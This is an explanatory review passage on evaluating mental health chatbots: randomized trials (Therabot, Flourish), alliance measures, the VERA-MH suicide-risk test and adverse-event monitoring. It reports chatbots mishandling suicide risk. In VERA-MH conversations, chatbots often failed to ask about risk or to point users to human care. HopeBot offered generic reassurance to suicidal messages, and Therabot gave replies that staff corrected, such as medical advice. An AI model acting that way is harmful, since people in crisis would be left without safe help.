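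Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average falls of 51% for depressive symptoms, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages describe only the Therabot users, and some of their improvement would have happened anyway. The difference between the groups is a better measure of Therabot's effect, and it was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is medium to large.

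But a waiting list is easy to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while Therabot users had daily reminders and the hope of getting better as well as the chatbot's replies. Heinz and colleagues accept that future trials should compare Therabot with another activity and with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

The trial's safety record also depended on staff. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies and that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Staff still had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Assuming about half the participants had access to Therabot,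 they sent about 26,000 messages, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. A study that rates a few hundred replies for empathy would probably not include any such event.

### Flourish and newer trials

Flourish is an app for improving wellbeing rather than treating illness. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list. Students with the app used it about 3.5 days a week.

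By week six, these students reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen app user would report more positive feelings than a randomly chosen student without the app about 59% of the time. Loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of psychological wellbeing) also changed slightly more favorably in the app group. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the groups.

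The smaller benefits are uncertain. The researchers tested at least twelve outcomes, and the six significant differences in trend had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve tests, though if the outcomes were unrelated, chance alone would usually produce at most one such result. The abstract also lists closeness to the community as a significant benefit, but its p-value was 0.07. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, although the other three led recruitment and data collection.

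*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a newer trial in which giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. The Therabot and Flourish trials were much shorter. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) appears to describe the same trial as Yesil. Having access to a chatbot doesn't ensure that people use it, so the result may not apply to mothers who would use one often.

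A chatbot's measured benefit depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pools trials in university students, including trials of older kinds of chatbot. Compared with little or no treatment, chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.41 standard deviations (three comparisons) and anxiety by 0.44 (four comparisons). In two comparisons with another conversational program, a chatbot called MYLO showed no reliable advantage. The range of plausible effects on depression was so wide that MYLO could have been much better or much worse than the other program.

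Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbot groups can separate the value of the therapy from the value of talking to any chatbot. But with about 60 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

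*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent review with a similar conclusion about generative AI as a whole. Depressive symptoms fell modestly in the trials, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology caused the drop.

### Therapeutic alliance

Many trials come closest to measuring empathy when they measure therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a patient and a therapist. In the Working Alliance Inventory, a common questionnaire, patients answer questions about this bond and about whether they and the therapist agree on the goals of treatment and how to reach them. A therapist who seems very caring could therefore still get a mediocre score from a patient who thinks the sessions aren't making progress.

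Therabot users gave it an average of 3.59 on the inventory's five-point scale. Heinz and colleagues call this score similar to those in ordinary outpatient therapy, while the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* calls it moderate.

People can form this bond with a chatbot quickly. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one based on CBT. Patients reported a strong alliance with both in the first week, and it grew slightly by the fourth. Alliance scores changed in the same way for both treatments, so they may depend more on how a chatbot talks than on which therapy it delivers.

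Feeling understood is part of this bond. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot study in which people who felt emotionally safe, validated and understood after a week also reported a stronger alliance. Participants gave both sets of ratings, so a good general impression of the chatbot could have raised both.

For human therapists, the link between alliance and recovery is well established but modest. The correlation is usually a little under 0.3, so alliance accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how patients do. Some of the correlation may arise because patients who are getting better come to think more highly of their therapist. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* calls alliance "a key predictor of positive treatment outcomes" and argues that empathetic AI dialogue helps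 to build it. That argument assumes a bond with a chatbot works like a bond with a person. Therabot's users reported both a bond and fewer symptoms, but averages for the whole group can't show whether the users with the strongest bond improved most.

Dropout makes the question harder to answer. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of an LLM-based chatbot, the people who dropped out had been more distressed at the start. The later alliance ratings therefore came mostly from people who were less distressed or more motivated to begin with.

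### VERA-MH and suicide risk

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, developed by a team at Spring Health, a US mental health company. An LLM plays the user, following a profile that sets the person's level of suicide risk and how openly they talk about it. An LLM judge then rates the whole conversation on five dimensions. It rates each one "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", or "not relevant" if the user shows no sign of risk. A single serious fault is enough for the worst rating.

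If a user wrote "Nobody would notice if I were gone", a chatbot might answer, "I'm so sorry. It makes sense that you feel invisible after your sister forgot you again. You matter, and you can call or text 988 at any time." If the conversation ended there, a clinician could reasonably give it the ratings in the middle column below. The last column shows how often clinicians gave the worst rating when they tested the rubric on other conversations.

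| Dimension | Rating of this reply | Ratings of "high potential for harm" in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Best practice: it responds to the hint by offering a crisis line | 4 of 270 (1.5%) |
| Confirms risk | High potential for harm: it never asks about suicidal thoughts or safety | 145 of 270 (53.7%) |
| Guides to human care | High potential for harm: it suggests neither professional help nor a trusted person | 134 of 270 (49.6%) |
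| Supportive conversation | Best practice: it validates the loneliness without encouraging suicidal thinking | 2 of 270 (0.7%) |
| Follows AI boundaries | Suboptimal: it doesn't mention that it is an AI | 37 of 270 (13.7%) |

The study, Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), used 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or an early version of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it involved. Some of the simulated users were at no risk, so the failure rates for at-risk users are higher than those in the table.

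The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. The LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.77 to 0.82, depending on the model. This is good agreement for such a difficult subject, but the judges missed 15% to 23% of the dimensions that the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, probably in large part because of the rule that one fault decides the rating.

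All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less. The clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic, and the users' openness about their risk matched their profiles in only 36.5% of ratings. That mismatch weakens the test because chatbots have the most trouble with users who only hint at danger. The test also leaves out users under 18 and risks other than suicide.

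### Scoring a chatbot as a therapist

Tests of clinical skill measure how well a chatbot conducts therapy. Training programs already rate human therapists by watching their sessions or reading transcripts. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, for example, has eleven items, including how well the therapist understands the patient, paces the session and applies CBT techniques.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but did not consistently adapt specific CBT techniques to each person.

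A CBT therapist might treat "she obviously doesn't care about me" as a belief to test, and ask the birthday writer for evidence for and against it. If the writer mentioned that her sister had driven four hours to see her in the hospital, a skilled therapist would return to that visit, while a less skilled one might move on to a standard list of thinking errors. Both could sound equally kind, so an empathy rating might not distinguish them.

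Some evaluations test knowledge of psychiatry rather than empathy. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* cites a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, answered 84% of exam-style psychiatric questions correctly. In a test of diagnostic reasoning, however, only 39% of GPT-4's positive diagnoses were right.

### The methods side by side

| Evaluation | What it scores | Who judges | Over how long | What it misses |
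|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy rating | How caring or understanding a reply seems | Onlookers, recipients or LLM judges | Often one reply | Kind replies that overlook a danger or endorse a mistaken view |
| Crisis rubric, such as DistressBench | Whether a reply contains the steps clinicians want | LLM judges, checked against clinicians | Usually one to three user messages | Whether the user would take those steps |
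| VERA-MH | How safely a chatbot handles suicide risk | LLM judges, checked against clinicians | Up to 20 turns | Other risks, and how real users react |
| Clinical skill scale | How well a chatbot conducts therapy | Trained raters | A therapy session | Whether the patient gets better |
| Alliance questionnaire | The bond, and agreement on goals and methods | The patient | One or more ratings over weeks | The views of people who have quit |
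| Randomized trial | Change in symptoms or wellbeing | Usually the patient, by questionnaire | Weeks to a year | Rare harms, and which part of the tool helped |
| Adverse event monitoring | Harms and near misses during use | Staff | As long as staff keep watching | Harms that the user never mentions |

### Are supportive chatbots safer?

The VERA-MH study is the best available test of whether supportive conversations are also safe, because the same clinicians rated both qualities in the same conversations. They rated a chatbot as having "high potential for harm" 145 times for failing to confirm risk properly. In at least 143 of these cases, the same clinician did not rate the chatbot's support as harmful. Almost every conversation passed on support, so the support ratings couldn't identify the unsafe ones. These totals don't show whether conversations with excellent support were a little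 safer than those with adequate support. The support dimension also covers more than empathy.

DistressBench had similar results, with the median model meeting far more of the criteria for compassion than for de-escalation. It used different conversations and newer models, so the pattern is probably not specific to one rubric.

Empathy may still affect safety indirectly. A cold chatbot could discourage someone from mentioning suicidal thoughts, leaving it unable to respond to them. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that people may tell a chatbot about such thoughts more freely than they would tell a person. That is an advantage only if the chatbot responds well. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* adds that a humanlike connection with a chatbot may also lead people to use it in a crisis instead of contacting a professional, or to treat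 it as a clinical authority.

### Good reviews from users, few records of harm

A two-part review of 21 studies of purpose-built generative AI chatbots for mental health shows the clearest contrast between how users experience these tools and what is known about their safety. The part on user experience, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, found moderate to high satisfaction and alliance, which it attributes to convenience, personalization and perceived empathy. But people commonly used the chatbots less over time, partly because inaccurate or unsuitable replies had reduced their trust.

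On safety, Olisaeloka and colleagues found that only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. The chatbot HopeBot failed to recognize simulated suicidal messages and offered generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

Therabot's trial was one of the two that monitored adverse events. The other, *Safety and User Experience*, tested a generative version of the Woebot chatbot for two weeks. It recorded only minor faults, such as a message that endorsed being hungover and a reply in Spanish to a user who had typed "bien". But rare harms are unlikely to appear in a trial that short. The trial also used a heavily filtered system, so its results don't apply to general-purpose chatbots.

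A study may report no harm because its researchers didn't look for it. The review of CBT chatbots found no serious adverse events directly attributable to a chatbot, but many of the studies it covered didn't report on adverse events at all. Most of the research on harm doesn't involve patients. Of the 29 articles on mental health support in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 18 tested chatbots on written cases or benchmarks, and only two studied patients' interactions with a chatbot.

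### Does empathy predict improvement?

*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a meta-analysis of how chatbots interact with people who have depression, found a favorable trend in symptoms, but the evidence was uncertain overall. It concludes that researchers still need to test directly whether particular ways of interacting reduce symptoms. A simpler first step would be to check whether people who felt more understood early on improved more later.

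The four-week trial of friendlier and colder chatbots comes closest, and it found no detectable benefit to emotional health from the friendlier style. That result weakens the case that warmth improves mental health by itself. But the chatbots didn't deliver therapy and the participants weren't patients, so empathy might still help by keeping people in a treatment that works. The exercise coach trial varied empathy within a program, but the trial was small and the program didn't treat a mental illness.

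The Flourish trial shows why evaluations need to specify the outcome. Users felt more positive and slightly less lonely, but their depression and anxiety didn't measurably change. That might reasonably satisfy a student who wanted a better mood, but a clinic choosing a treatment for depression would need evidence that the app reduces depression, which the trial did not find.
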